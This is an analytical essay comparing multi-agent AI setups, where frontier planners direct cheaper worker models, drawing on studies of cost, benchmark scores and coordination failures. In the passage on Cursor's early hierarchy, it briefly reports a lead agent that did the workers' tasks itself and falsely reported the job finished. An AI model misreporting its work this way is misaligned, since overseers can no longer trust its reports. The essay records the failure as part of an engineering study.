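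The planner in Ruan and colleagues' system chooses a model by weighing listed prices against the difficulty of the subtask. Ruan and colleagues also had another model rewrite the planner's instructions over five rounds, using records of earlier runs. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, while the average cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57, so better instructions seem to improve the choice of model. As a starting point, UT Austin suggests a fast, cheap model for locating files and collecting measurements, and a strong one for challenging a design.

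Once the briefs are ready, the planner can start all the independent subtasks together. Anthropic's planner runs three to five workers at once, and each worker uses three or more tools at the same time. Running workers and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a planner-worker system as r rounds of work by n workers. Adding workers allows more subtasks to run in each round, but the rounds still have to happen in order. The learning-rate project has at least three rounds: finding the code, training the four versions and tabulating the results.

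In Anthropic's 2025 system, the planner waited for every worker in a round to finish before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the rest, and the planner couldn't redirect a worker that had strayed from its task. Training runs make these waits much longer. If eleven of twelve runs finish overnight and one crashes, a planner that waits for all twelve may delay useful work on the eleven. Adding workers also can't speed up training if the project has only enough graphics processors for two runs at a time.

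### Taking back reports and revising the plan

A worker in Ruan and colleagues' system returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if something failed. On tasks in a computer terminal, it also has to mark the job as done or partial and list which steps worked and which didn't, because the next worker starts on a clean machine and has to repeat the successful ones. The planner has instructions not to accept "done" on trust. It compares the tests the worker ran with the original requirements and sends the job out again if a test is missing.

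Cursor's reports, which it calls *handoffs*, also include concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the instructions. For experiments, these are probably the most valuable part of the report, because they would reveal a change such as a halved batch size.

Detail gets lost when one model summarizes another's summary. UT Austin warns that source links, qualifications and open questions are lost first. The remedy, which Anthropic also recommends, is for workers to save their full results as files and return only a short message with the file locations. A later worker can then read the original measurements instead of a paraphrase, and the planner's context stays small.

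Checking on workers can undo that advantage. When Garg's planner checked a running worker's status, the tool returned the worker's entire transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. A second check did the same, and both transcripts stayed in the planner's context for every later step. The model rated this the most expensive mistake of the session, although Garg had no measurements to confirm that.

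After reading the workers' reports, the planner decides what to do next. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which the planner had to find how many figures in a museum's set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. Its first brief included guessed catalog numbers. The worker reported that these belonged to unrelated artworks, so the next brief ruled them out and suggested others. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the planner passed this on to the sixth. By the seventh attempt, the planner's tentative answer was eleven. It ordered more checks of the other animals, then gave that answer, which was correct. The whole process took ten attempts and cost $3.06.

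Ten attempts at a question about figurines is a lot, and the planner's own bad guess caused part of the trouble. But the example also shows why a failed worker should report what it found. In research, a training run that diverges at step 4,000 can be very informative if the report includes the step and the settings.

### Agents without a planner

Before Cursor adopted a hierarchy, its agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, locking it so that no other agent could change it at the same time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

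Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had updated the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

Adding a planner didn't work immediately either. One version planned everything in advance, adapted badly to new problems and could go no faster than its slowest worker. Another gave a single lead agent so many duties, including planning, supervising, editing and merging, that it stopped starting workers, did the work itself and reported the job finished when it wasn't. The design that lasted has planners that never write code, subplanners for large areas, and workers that are given information only about their own task. It ran for a week on the browser and made around 1,000 commits an hour at its peak, though the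 browser fell far short of polished software.

An Anthropic project from the same period got much further without a planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent picked whatever problem looked most obvious and claimed it by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose again. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

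One reason for the difference may be that Carlini's agents each claimed a separate file, while Cursor's all competed for one. The agents also ran on different models. But the compiler's tests probably mattered more, because there are hundreds of them and each failing test is a ready-made subtask with its own check. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which was one enormous task, they got stuck because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs.

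Carlini acted as a kind of planner, finding a way to divide the job when the agents couldn't. Some AI research already comes in separate parts, such as a search through two hundred combinations of settings, and a simple task list may be enough to organize it. Finding out why a large model learns more slowly than expected from a small one is more like the kernel job, where someone first has to find a way to divide the work.

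### Cursor's SQLite experiment

The most detailed public test of frontier planners with cheap workers is Lin's, published in July 2026. Cursor gave its agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told them to build the whole program in the language Rust. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet.

Cursor graded the result with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers. The score was the share of queries the new database answered correctly. The agents didn't know this test existed. After each run, Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating and for parts the agents had neglected.

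Cursor tried four combinations of models with an old and a new version of its harness, and the new version did better with all four. After four hours, scores ranged from 73% to 85% on the new version and from 11% to 77% on the old one. Every combination eventually reached 100% on the new version. The costs below are for the new version and come partly from a chart described in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

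| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive model. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most, but their share of the cost varied more. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, about 31% of the total. When GPT-5.5 was both planner and worker, the workers cost $9,373, or 89% of the total.

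The Decoder attributes the gap between those two worker bills almost entirely to price, but by its own count the GPT-5.5 run also used far more tokens, 14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion for the Opus run. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in each run, so the GPT-5.5 workers used at least 10.1 billion, or at least about four times as many as the Composer workers in the Opus run. The worker bills differed by a factor of 23, so the difference in average price per token can explain at most a factor of six. It is unclear whether the extra tokens were due to the GPT-5.5 planner, the GPT-5.5 workers or chance.

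Comparing runs with the same planner gives a better estimate of what cheap workers save. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 on its own, which cost $5,153. Using Composer for the work below the planning level cut that by 74%. For Fable 5, the cost fell by 89%, from $20,057 to $2,234. These comparisons are fair only if the results were about equally good, and Cursor graded the single-model runs only informally.

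In the two runs with Composer workers, Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but its planning bill was slightly smaller because it used far fewer tokens. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as the Opus planner's workers, and the whole run cost $895 more. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out. Its finished database also had 9,908 lines of core code, compared with 4,645 for the Opus version, which is consistent with less economical direction. With only one run of each, the difference could also be luck. A planner's own bill is a poor guide to the total cost of using it, because its decisions determine how much work its workers do.

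### How the agents got in each other's way

The old and new harnesses used the same models, so the improvement came from better coordination. The difference was greatest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor had to pause the run on the old harness less than two hours in.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
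| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. Many of the old harness's 68,000 commits were agents redoing and undoing each other's work, so the total overstates how productive they were.

Some problems arose because two planners, unaware of each other, would each design the same component. The old Grok run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor responded by requiring planners to make design decisions themselves and never leave the same decision to two branches. In other cases, planners knew about each other but disagreed, and kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor had them record decisions in shared documents, and linked the code to the document it depended on. If two documents contradicted each other, another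 agent reconciled them, and the links showed which code had to change.

Workers handled merge conflicts badly. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, because resolving the conflict properly meant understanding the other agent's task. The new harness gives each conflict to a neutral agent. Most conflicts had been happening in files that had grown too large, so the harness also lets a worker flag such a file, then blocks further changes to it until an outside agent has split it up.

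Cursor introduced these remedies along with several others, including stacked reviews and a shared notebook of surprises for later agents, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The combined changes also made the finished programs far smaller. With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed the full test, but the old one's program had 64,305 lines of core code, more than six times as many as the new one's.

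A research project with five workers can easily end up with two definitions of the test set, even though it won't have 70,000 merge conflicts. The mismatched definitions are harder to notice, because conflicting code usually fails to merge or compile, while incompatible measurements can go into the same table without causing an error. Cursor could also let small errors stand for a while, since another agent would soon fix them. In a research project, if an error in the shared data-loading code lasts for a day, every experiment from that day may have to be run again.

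### How far the SQLite result carries

Cursor sells coding agents and makes Composer, the cheap worker model in the experiment, so it has an interest in concluding that pairing Composer with a frontier planner is good value. It also chose the task, ran the experiment and published the results itself. It had wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol too, but replaced it with GPT-5.5 after Sol's runs spiraled out of control and it had no time to adjust the prompts. The design might therefore depend more on the choice of model than the four successes suggest.

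Cursor didn't test Composer in both roles or a cheap planner with frontier workers, so the experiment can't show that the planner needed to be a frontier model. Grok 4.5 in both roles cost less than Fable 5 with Composer and reached the same final score. On this evidence, using a moderately priced model for both roles can be better value than pairing an expensive planner with cheap workers.

The task was unusually favorable. Its 835-page manual specified in detail what the finished program should do, and SQLite is so widely used that the models had very likely seen its source code during training, even though Cursor withheld it from the agents. Lin argues that cheap models can follow along once a frontier planner has turned an ambiguous goal into explicit instructions. Here, the manual had removed much of the ambiguity before the planner started. In the learning-rate project, the planner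 can write equally explicit briefs for the four training runs, but it can't write the brief for the follow-up experiment until it has interpreted their results.

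## Deciding which roles need the frontier model

Cursor's experiment didn't show whether the planner has to be a frontier model. Testing that requires changing the model in one role while keeping everything else fixed, as several 2026 studies do. Most find that a strong planner is worth paying for. They disagree more about the workers, especially about whether a cheap model should write the code.

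### Explorers, implementers and verifiers

The most detailed of these studies is *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, in which Samway and colleagues tested teams on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 programs ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. An agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests score the result. The scores below are out of 100.

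OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna scored 57.7, 47.1 and 37.4 when each worked alone with the same detailed instructions. Luna's tokens cost roughly a twentieth as much as Sol's.

In most of the runs, Sol was the planner, and its instructions limited what it could delegate. In three versions, workers could only explore how the original program behaved, only implement the new one, or only verify the result, and Sol did everything else itself. In a fourth, workers did all three jobs. The paper confusingly calls the workers who explore "planners", so its finding that cheap "planners" are worth using is about workers who gather facts. It doesn't mean that a cheap model can run the project.

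These are the average scores and costs per program when Sol kept working while its workers ran:

| Work done by workers | Sol workers | Luna workers |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sol alone) | 57.7 for $0.38 | – |
| Exploration | 63.6 for $1.24 | 60.5 for $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3 for $0.84 | 56.3 for $0.45 |
| Verification | 59.1 for $1.15 | 58.1 for $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 for $2.55 | 58.1 for $0.72 |

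Sol explorers did as well as Sol workers at every stage, for half the price. To compare teams that cost different amounts, Samway and colleagues divide the score a team gains by the money it adds:

`η = (R_team − R_alone) / (C_team − C_alone)`

where R is the average score and C the total cost of the benchmark. Luna explorers recovered 47.5% of the gain from Sol explorers for 13.9% of the added cost, so each extra dollar bought about 3.4 times as much.

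The paper also reports an advantage of about 13 times from runs in which Sol waited for its workers to finish, but the 3.4 figure is a safer guide. In the runs with waiting, Luna explorers added only about two cents per program to the cost of Sol alone, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very sensitive to small changes in cost.

With Luna implementers, the team scored 1.4 points less than Sol working alone and cost 7 cents more. The drop in score is small but probably real, since each figure is an average of three runs and the averages for repeated runs usually differed by less than a point.

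Replacing Sol workers with Luna workers lowered the score by about the same amount for exploration (3.1 points) as for implementation (3.0 points), so the table doesn't support the conclusion that Luna is good at exploring and bad at writing code. Sol explorers had added 5.9 points, so Luna explorers still improved the score. Sol implementers had added only 1.6, so Luna implementers lowered it. On ProgramBench the hard part is finding out what the original program does, and splitting up the coding doesn't help much, whichever model does it.

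Better instructions helped about as much as a team. Sol alone scored 52.1 with a minimal prompt and 57.7 when told to explore, then implement, then verify. That gain of 5.6 points cost 14 cents per program, whereas adding Sol explorers produced a similar gain for 86 cents.

### Adding more cheap workers

Samway and colleagues also fixed the number of Luna workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16. Adding explorers kept improving the score, but adding implementers or verifiers stopped helping beyond four workers.

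Judging from the logs, this seems to be because sixteen explorers returned far more information than two, while sixteen implementers only cut the same plan into smaller pieces. Each explorer ran the original program about seven times, regardless of how many others there were. As implementers were added, their briefs shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400, and Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%. But Sol ran the original program five or six times in its final check, whether it was combining two pieces or sixteen.

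The team with sixteen Luna explorers came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. That all-Sol team must be the one that delegated everything, at $2.55 per program, because 70% off the cost of the team that delegated only exploration would be less than the cost of Sol alone. The exploration-only team is the better benchmark, since it scored slightly higher for $1.24. Against that team, the saving is a little under 40%, which is still a good result, though it comes from a single run.

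A research project has plenty of exploration that many cheap workers could do, such as reading old experiment logs or finding every script that touches the learning rate. But adding workers helps only if there is more information to find. If the whole answer is in three files, a fourth worker will mostly repeat what the others found.

### How much the planner matters

With Luna explorers, the team scored about 43 when Luna was also the planner, 52 with Terra as planner and 60 with Sol. Terra with Luna explorers scored 10.3% lower than Sol working alone but cost about half as much. Adding cheap explorers raised every planner's score, but not enough to make up for a weaker planner.

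A high price doesn't guarantee a good planner either. When Samway and colleagues gave other models the same tools and prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly delegated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated readily but gained nothing from it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points from delegating, at 2.3 times the cost of working alone. Most of that comparison covers only 30 programs, but it is a reason to test how well a model plans and delegates instead of relying on its coding scores.

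*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) looked at the same question for search. In its system, a planner breaks a question into simple subquestions, workers search a copy of Wikipedia and report back, and a third model writes the final answer from the questions and reports. The third model was always Qwen3-32B, and it never saw the planner's reasoning. Otherwise, a stronger planner might have raised the score just by writing better answers.

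The study used six models, ranging in size from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the smallest model as worker, switching the planner from the smallest model to the largest raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%, about 11 points. With the largest model as planner, switching the workers from the smallest model to the largest raised it from 39.2% to 41.8%, about 2.6 points.

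One failure shows how a weak planner can lead to a wrong answer. The task was to identify the paternal grandmother of a Scottish earl. The large model planned to find his father and then the father's mother. The small model had its worker look up the earl's mother instead. The worker identified her correctly, but the system then named the wrong woman as the grandmother.

The two sweeps cover the same range of models, which makes the comparison fairly good, but the planners were all tested with the weakest workers and the workers were all tested with the strongest planner. Other results in the paper show that this matters. Replacing 1.7-billion-parameter workers with 14-billion-parameter ones added 1.5 points under DeepSeek and 4.3 under a 14-billion-parameter planner. A strong planner produces questions that even a weak worker can answer, so worker quality matters less.

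Cai and colleagues never tested the smallest planner with the largest workers. If the workers mattered as much as the planner overall, that pairing would score 39.2%, the same as the largest planner with the smallest workers. The grandmother example makes this seem unlikely, so the planner probably does matter more, even if the ratio isn't four to one.

### Tasks where the worker matters more

The opposite pattern also occurs. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, introduce AgentCARD, which tests different pairs of planner and worker on five existing benchmarks. To measure how much each role matters, they take a weaker model W and a stronger model S and run all four combinations. If a_SW is the score with the strong model as planner and the weak one as worker, then

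`planner's value = ½(a_SW − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_WS)`

`worker's value = ½(a_WS − a_WW) + ½(a_SS − a_SW)`

This is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. It averages the gain from upgrading a role first with the gain from upgrading it second, so it doesn't matter that the two sweeps start in different places.

On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the weak model was Qwen3.5-4B and the strong one Qwen3.5-27B. The pair scored 28.7% with the weak model in both roles, 20.0% with only the planner upgraded, 60.0% with only the worker upgraded and 57.3% with both upgraded. The worker's value is therefore 34.3 points, and the planner's is −5.7. On MedAgentBench, where agents look things up in medical records, the planner's value was 29.0 and the worker's only 3.0. As on FinanceBench, the worker mattered more in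 mathematics and general tool use. On software bugs, the planner mattered more for small models, while for two larger commercial models the values were nearly equal, at 25.3 for the planner and 22.6 for the worker.

The roles in this study explain part of the disagreement. An AgentCARD planner writes a short plan and hands over to the worker, which has to deal with anything the plan doesn't cover. In the search study, the planner read the reports and could send out new questions for up to four rounds, and each worker had only a simple question to answer. A worker that has to decide which figures in a financial report are relevant is doing some of the planner's job. A research worker told to "find out why the loss jumped" is in much the same position.

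Even where the worker matters most, it may not need to be a frontier model. The 60.0% on FinanceBench came from two small models that anyone can download, while Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles scored 45.3%. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 planning for Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at $0.11 per problem, while Opus in both roles scored 80.2% at $1.28. Once a worker is good enough for the job, a more expensive model seems to add little.

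Some of the AgentCARD results are strange. As the worker on software bugs, GLM-5.1 fixed 72% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, 68% with its own plans, and only 32% with plans from Opus 4.6. It's hard to believe that Opus plans that much worse than a model that can run on one graphics card. A mismatch between how Opus writes plans and how GLM reads them, or a fault in the setup, seems more likely. Either way, separate scores for two models may not predict how well they will work together.

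Jiang and colleagues also added a model that checks the plan before the worker starts. On general tool use, the system scored 83.8% at 3.9 cents per task when GLM-5.1 wrote the plans and GPT-5.4 checked them. It scored 80.4% at 4.2 cents when GPT-5.4 wrote the plans without a checker. Having GLM-5.1 check GPT-5.4's plans lowered the score to 75.3%. In these tests, a checker helped most when it was the better planner. Using a frontier model to correct a cheap model's plan can therefore sometimes cost less than having it write the plan, but a cheap model shouldn't overrule a frontier model's plan.

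### Training a small model for one role

All of these comparisons use models more or less as their developers released them. Training a small model for one role can change the result.

Cai and colleagues found that their smallest worker searched once and stopped in 99.8% of cases, while a much stronger model searched again about 40% of the time. To correct this, they trained the small model on examples from the stronger one, including cases where the first search had failed and a second had found the answer. The trained worker answered 41.8% of the questions exactly right, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash in that role, and used 37% fewer tokens. It did equally well under a different planner, GLM-5.1.

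A worker model's training has to fit its role. The lowest-scoring worker, when another model judged whether the answers were right, was a larger model that other researchers had trained to answer whole questions by searching. Cai and colleagues suggest that it kept replanning the whole search instead of answering the small question it was given.

Garg, Nitin and Huang report a similar result for coding agents in *Terminus-4B* (2026). They trained a small model to run terminal commands for a larger agent, such as those that build a program or run its tests. According to the abstract, the small model performed about as well as frontier models in that role and cut token use by up to 30%. A worker that launches training jobs and reads their logs would do much the same thing, so this seems like one of the easier parts of a research project to hand to a specialized model.

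Training can also produce a small planner that directs larger models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to assign work to seven possible workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each problem, the Conductor writes up to five subtasks, picks a worker for each, and decides which earlier answers that worker may read. For a programming puzzle, it had one model devise an algorithm and another write the code.

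The Conductor learned by trial and error on 960 problems with known answers. It received full reward for a correct final answer, half for a wrong one, and none for a plan the software couldn't read. It then beat all of its workers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for the best worker. Its average over seven benchmarks was 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.

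*ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter planner, trained with rewards for correct answers, low cost and respecting the user's choice of tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes another small model built for delegation, but it works with a second small model rather than directing larger ones.

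These results show that the planner doesn't always have to be the strongest model. But training replaced only part of the planner's ability, namely knowing what each worker is good at and how to instruct it. The Conductor could still leave the difficult reasoning to GPT-5 or Gemini, and it learned during training to assign planning to some of its workers. In its basic form, it also fixes the whole sequence of steps before any worker starts, so it never has to change the plan after a surprising result.

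Training a research planner this way would be much harder. The Conductor's training took 200 rounds of 256 samples, or about 51,000 attempted plans, and each could be graded against a known answer. A chemistry question takes a few minutes to attempt, while a project like the learning-rate one takes days of computing and has no known answer to grade against.

### Whether cheap workers can write the code

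Cursor's cheap worker models wrote nearly all of a working database, but Sol did slightly worse with Luna implementers than alone. Two other results are closer to Cursor's.

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, paired Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner with the much cheaper GPT-5-mini as worker on 200 software bugs. Sonnet could only read and write text and had no access to the code. It sent workers to look at particular files, wrote a plan with specific changes, had a worker make them, and reviewed the result for up to three rounds. The pair fixed 62% of the bugs, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5-mini alone. The pair's lead over Sonnet was only four bugs, so the two performed about equally. GPT-5-mini wrote all of the pair's code, and Liu estimates that the pair used about a fifth as many Sonnet tokens as Sonnet alone.

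In the AgentCARD tests, MiniMax-M2.7 fixed 76.2% of bugs when it implemented plans from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 fixed 68.2% when it both planned and implemented the fixes. Cheap implementers can therefore do well under some conditions, and the studies differ in at least four ways that could explain why.

One possible explanation is how much weaker the worker is than the planner. Luna implementers slightly helped Terra, which scored 48.2 with them and 47.1 alone, but they hurt Sol. Luna alone is about 10 points behind Terra and 20 behind Sol, so a small gap may be tolerable where a large one isn't. Cursor's Composer model might be closer to a frontier model than Luna is, though no one has published a test of both on the same task. But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax-M2.7 fixed only 20.2% of the bugs with its own plans and did very well with plans from GPT-5.4.

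The level of detail in the specification is a better-supported explanation. Cursor's agents had the SQLite manual, and Liu's workers had an existing program, a bug report and a plan, whereas the implementers on ProgramBench had a short brief and ran the original program only about once each. Samway and colleagues also used Commit0, a benchmark that gives the agent the outline of a software library and a full set of tests and asks it to fill in the missing code. Implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of the ten settings they tried on it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmark run covered just 16 libraries and Sol was already perfect on 12 of them.

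More detailed instructions don't always help, because the planner can be wrong about the code. Liu compared three ways of instructing the worker on 50 bugs. The worker fixed 52% when told to follow the plan exactly, 54% when allowed to use its own judgment throughout, and 64% when given freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections afterward. Liu warns that results on small samples can vary by 10 points between identical runs, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. The approach is still sensible, because the first attempt shows what the code is like and the planner can then write precise corrections.

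The setups also differ in how the pieces get combined. In the bug-fixing studies, a single worker usually produced one small change, so there was little to combine. Cursor used separate agents to settle conflicts and had several layers of review. On ProgramBench, Sol had to fit the pieces together by itself, and it didn't do more checking when there were more pieces.

The biggest difference is the time available for repair. An average ProgramBench attempt with Luna implementers took three and a half minutes and cost 45 cents, while Cursor's cheapest run cost about 3,000 times as much. After four hours, Cursor's databases still failed some test queries. If Cursor had stopped after a few minutes, its cheap workers might have looked bad too.

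Nobody has tested this by giving a Sol and Luna team several hours on ProgramBench. Repair also isn't enough by itself. When Liu had Sonnet only review GPT-5-mini's work, without exploring or planning first, the pair fixed 53% of the bugs, just two points more than GPT-5-mini alone. Direction from a weak model didn't help either, as GPT-5-mini fixed 42% of a smaller set of bugs when it acted as its own planner, compared with 44% when it worked alone.

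The specification is therefore the best-supported explanation for the conflict, and repair time is the most plausible reason that Cursor's workers reached a perfect score. A cheap model can write code if the planner can specify what the code should do and someone will find and fix the mistakes before anyone relies on the result.

Changing the warm-up in an existing training script meets both conditions fairly easily, but writing a new training method from a rough idea often meets neither. The planner may not know what the method should do until it sees the first results, and a mistake in the mathematics can produce a script that runs without errors but trains a slightly worse model.

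### A rule for assigning models

The evidence supports the following starting point.

| Role | Start with | Change it if |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A frontier model | A cheaper model does as well on the same jobs, or there are hundreds of jobs with known answers to train one on |
| Explorer | A cheap model, with several working at once | The frontier model finds important things in the same files that the explorers missed |
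| Implementer | A cheap model if the brief can define the result and a test can check it, and otherwise the frontier model | Finding and repairing mistakes costs more than the cheap model saves |
| Checker | A model at least as capable as the one whose work it checks | An automatic test can do the checking |

Before building any of this, it's worth testing how well the frontier model does alone with good instructions. A team of models is only worth building if it can beat that result at a reasonable price.

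If the choice is still unclear, a team can run a sample of jobs with all four combinations of cheap and frontier planners and workers, then apply the AgentCARD formulas. Suppose cheap models in both roles complete 40% of the jobs, a frontier planner with cheap workers completes 60%, a cheap planner with frontier workers completes 50%, and frontier models in both roles complete 65%. Upgrading the planner is then worth ½(20) + ½(15) = 17.5 points, and upgrading the workers is worth ½(10) + ½(5) = 7.5 points. If the frontier planner costs $1 more per job and frontier workers cost $6 more, the planner upgrade adds 17.5 points per dollar and the worker upgrade adds 1.25.

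The sample has to be fairly large. With 50 jobs for each combination, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. That makes whole research projects impractical as test jobs, but most groups have hundreds of small subtasks in their records, such as finding a setting, restarting a failed run or collecting results from logs. Groups can test cheap workers on these subtasks and keep a frontier model as planner until there is better evidence about that role.

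## Working out what delegation costs and saves

Even with cheap workers, the planner does part of the job itself, writes the briefs and reviews the reports. It makes all those calls at frontier prices, which limits how much a team can save. As a fraction of what the job would cost on the frontier model alone, the total is

`relative cost = k + b + d r x`

where k is the work the planner keeps, b is the cost of briefing and reviewing, and d is the work it hands over, priced as if the frontier model had done it. The worker's price per token, as a fraction of the frontier model's, is r. The last term, x, is the number of tokens the worker uses for each one the frontier model would have used.

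Suppose a job would cost $10 on the frontier model. The planner keeps $3 worth of the work, delegates the other $7 worth, and spends $1 on briefs and reviews. The workers' tokens cost a twentieth as much, but the workers need twice as many, so their part costs $0.70 and the whole job costs $4.70.

Delegation would still cost $4.00 if the workers were free. This minimum, k + b, depends only on the planner. Using workers at an eightieth of the frontier price instead of a twentieth would save another 53 cents, and halving the cost of briefs and reviews would save 50 cents. Once workers are this cheap, improving the briefs can save about the same amount as switching to much cheaper workers.

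Delegation saves money as long as the total is below 1. In the example, briefing and reviewing could cost up to $6.30 before the saving disappeared. But k and d don't have to add up to 1, because a good division of work can remove some steps and a bad one can add more. If delegation also changes how often the job succeeds, the fair comparison is the cost per successful job.

### Current prices

Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token of new input or output for its top model, Claude Fable 5.2, as for its cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5. The ratio is the same for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. Middle-tier models, from GPT-6.1 Terra to Claude Opus 5.5, cost between an eighth and a half as much as the top models. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for its most capable Flash model, but both prices will double on January 1, 2027.

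The price ratio r isn't a single number, because discounts on cached input differ between models. This table shows how many times cheaper each worker is than its planner:

| Planner | Worker | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 4 | 4 |
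| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 40 | 80 |

Opus 5.5 is poor value as a worker for Fable 5.2 on long subtasks because re-reading costs the same on both. The 40-call job that costs $1.73 on Fable would cost about $1.05 on Opus, or 61% as much, and the gap would shrink in a longer session.

These ratios change quickly. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, price cuts that summer lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's input price from a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's to a twentieth. In the $10 example, that change would lower the total from $6.80 to $4.70. A further drop to an eightieth, roughly the current price ratio between the cheapest and top models, would lower it only to about $4.18.

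Both companies also offer discounts for work that can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off requests sent in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% off if given two hours to respond and 40% off if given eight. These discounts suit a job such as grading 50,000 separate answers, but they are nearly useless for an agent, which can't make its next call until it has the result of the last one.

### Delegent's coding results

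*Delegent*, by Lingwei Gu and Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo, gives enough detail to fill in much of the formula. Minions, a 2025 system that Gu and Lin cite, had already paired an expensive cloud model with a small local one, using the cloud model to break up tasks on long documents for the local model. Gu and Lin applied the idea to long jobs in which the frontier model decides as it goes what to hand off.

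The planner was GPT-6.1 Sol. The workers ran on either Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that fits on one workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. For comparison, Sol also did the same tasks alone in the same harness. The tasks were 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 75 harder ones from SWE-bench Pro, and 50 long engineering tasks from DeepSWE. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked.

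| Average cost per task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | $0.24 | $0.62 | $2.11 |
| Sol with Qwen, counting only Sol | $0.11 | $0.23 | $0.70 |
| Sol with Qwen, counting both | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.81 |
| Sol with MiniCPM, counting only Sol | $0.13 | $0.27 | $0.71 |

Cheap workers made almost no difference to how many tasks Sol solved. On DeepSWE, Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks alone, 29 with Qwen and 30 with MiniCPM. Across all three sets, it solved 138 of 175 alone, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM.

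On DeepSWE, k + b was about 0.33. Free workers cut the cost of the job by a factor of three, the most that lower worker prices alone could save. Paying for Qwen at the rates of Chutes, a company that hosts open models, still cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

Most of Sol's remaining 70 cents probably went to its own work rather than to supervising the workers, though the published figures don't separate the two. Its briefs averaged 45 words, cost less than a tenth of a cent each to write, and called for reports of at most 150 words. Sol also read and edited code about as often as it did when working without the workers. Reducing the 70 cents would therefore probably require Sol to do less of the coding itself.

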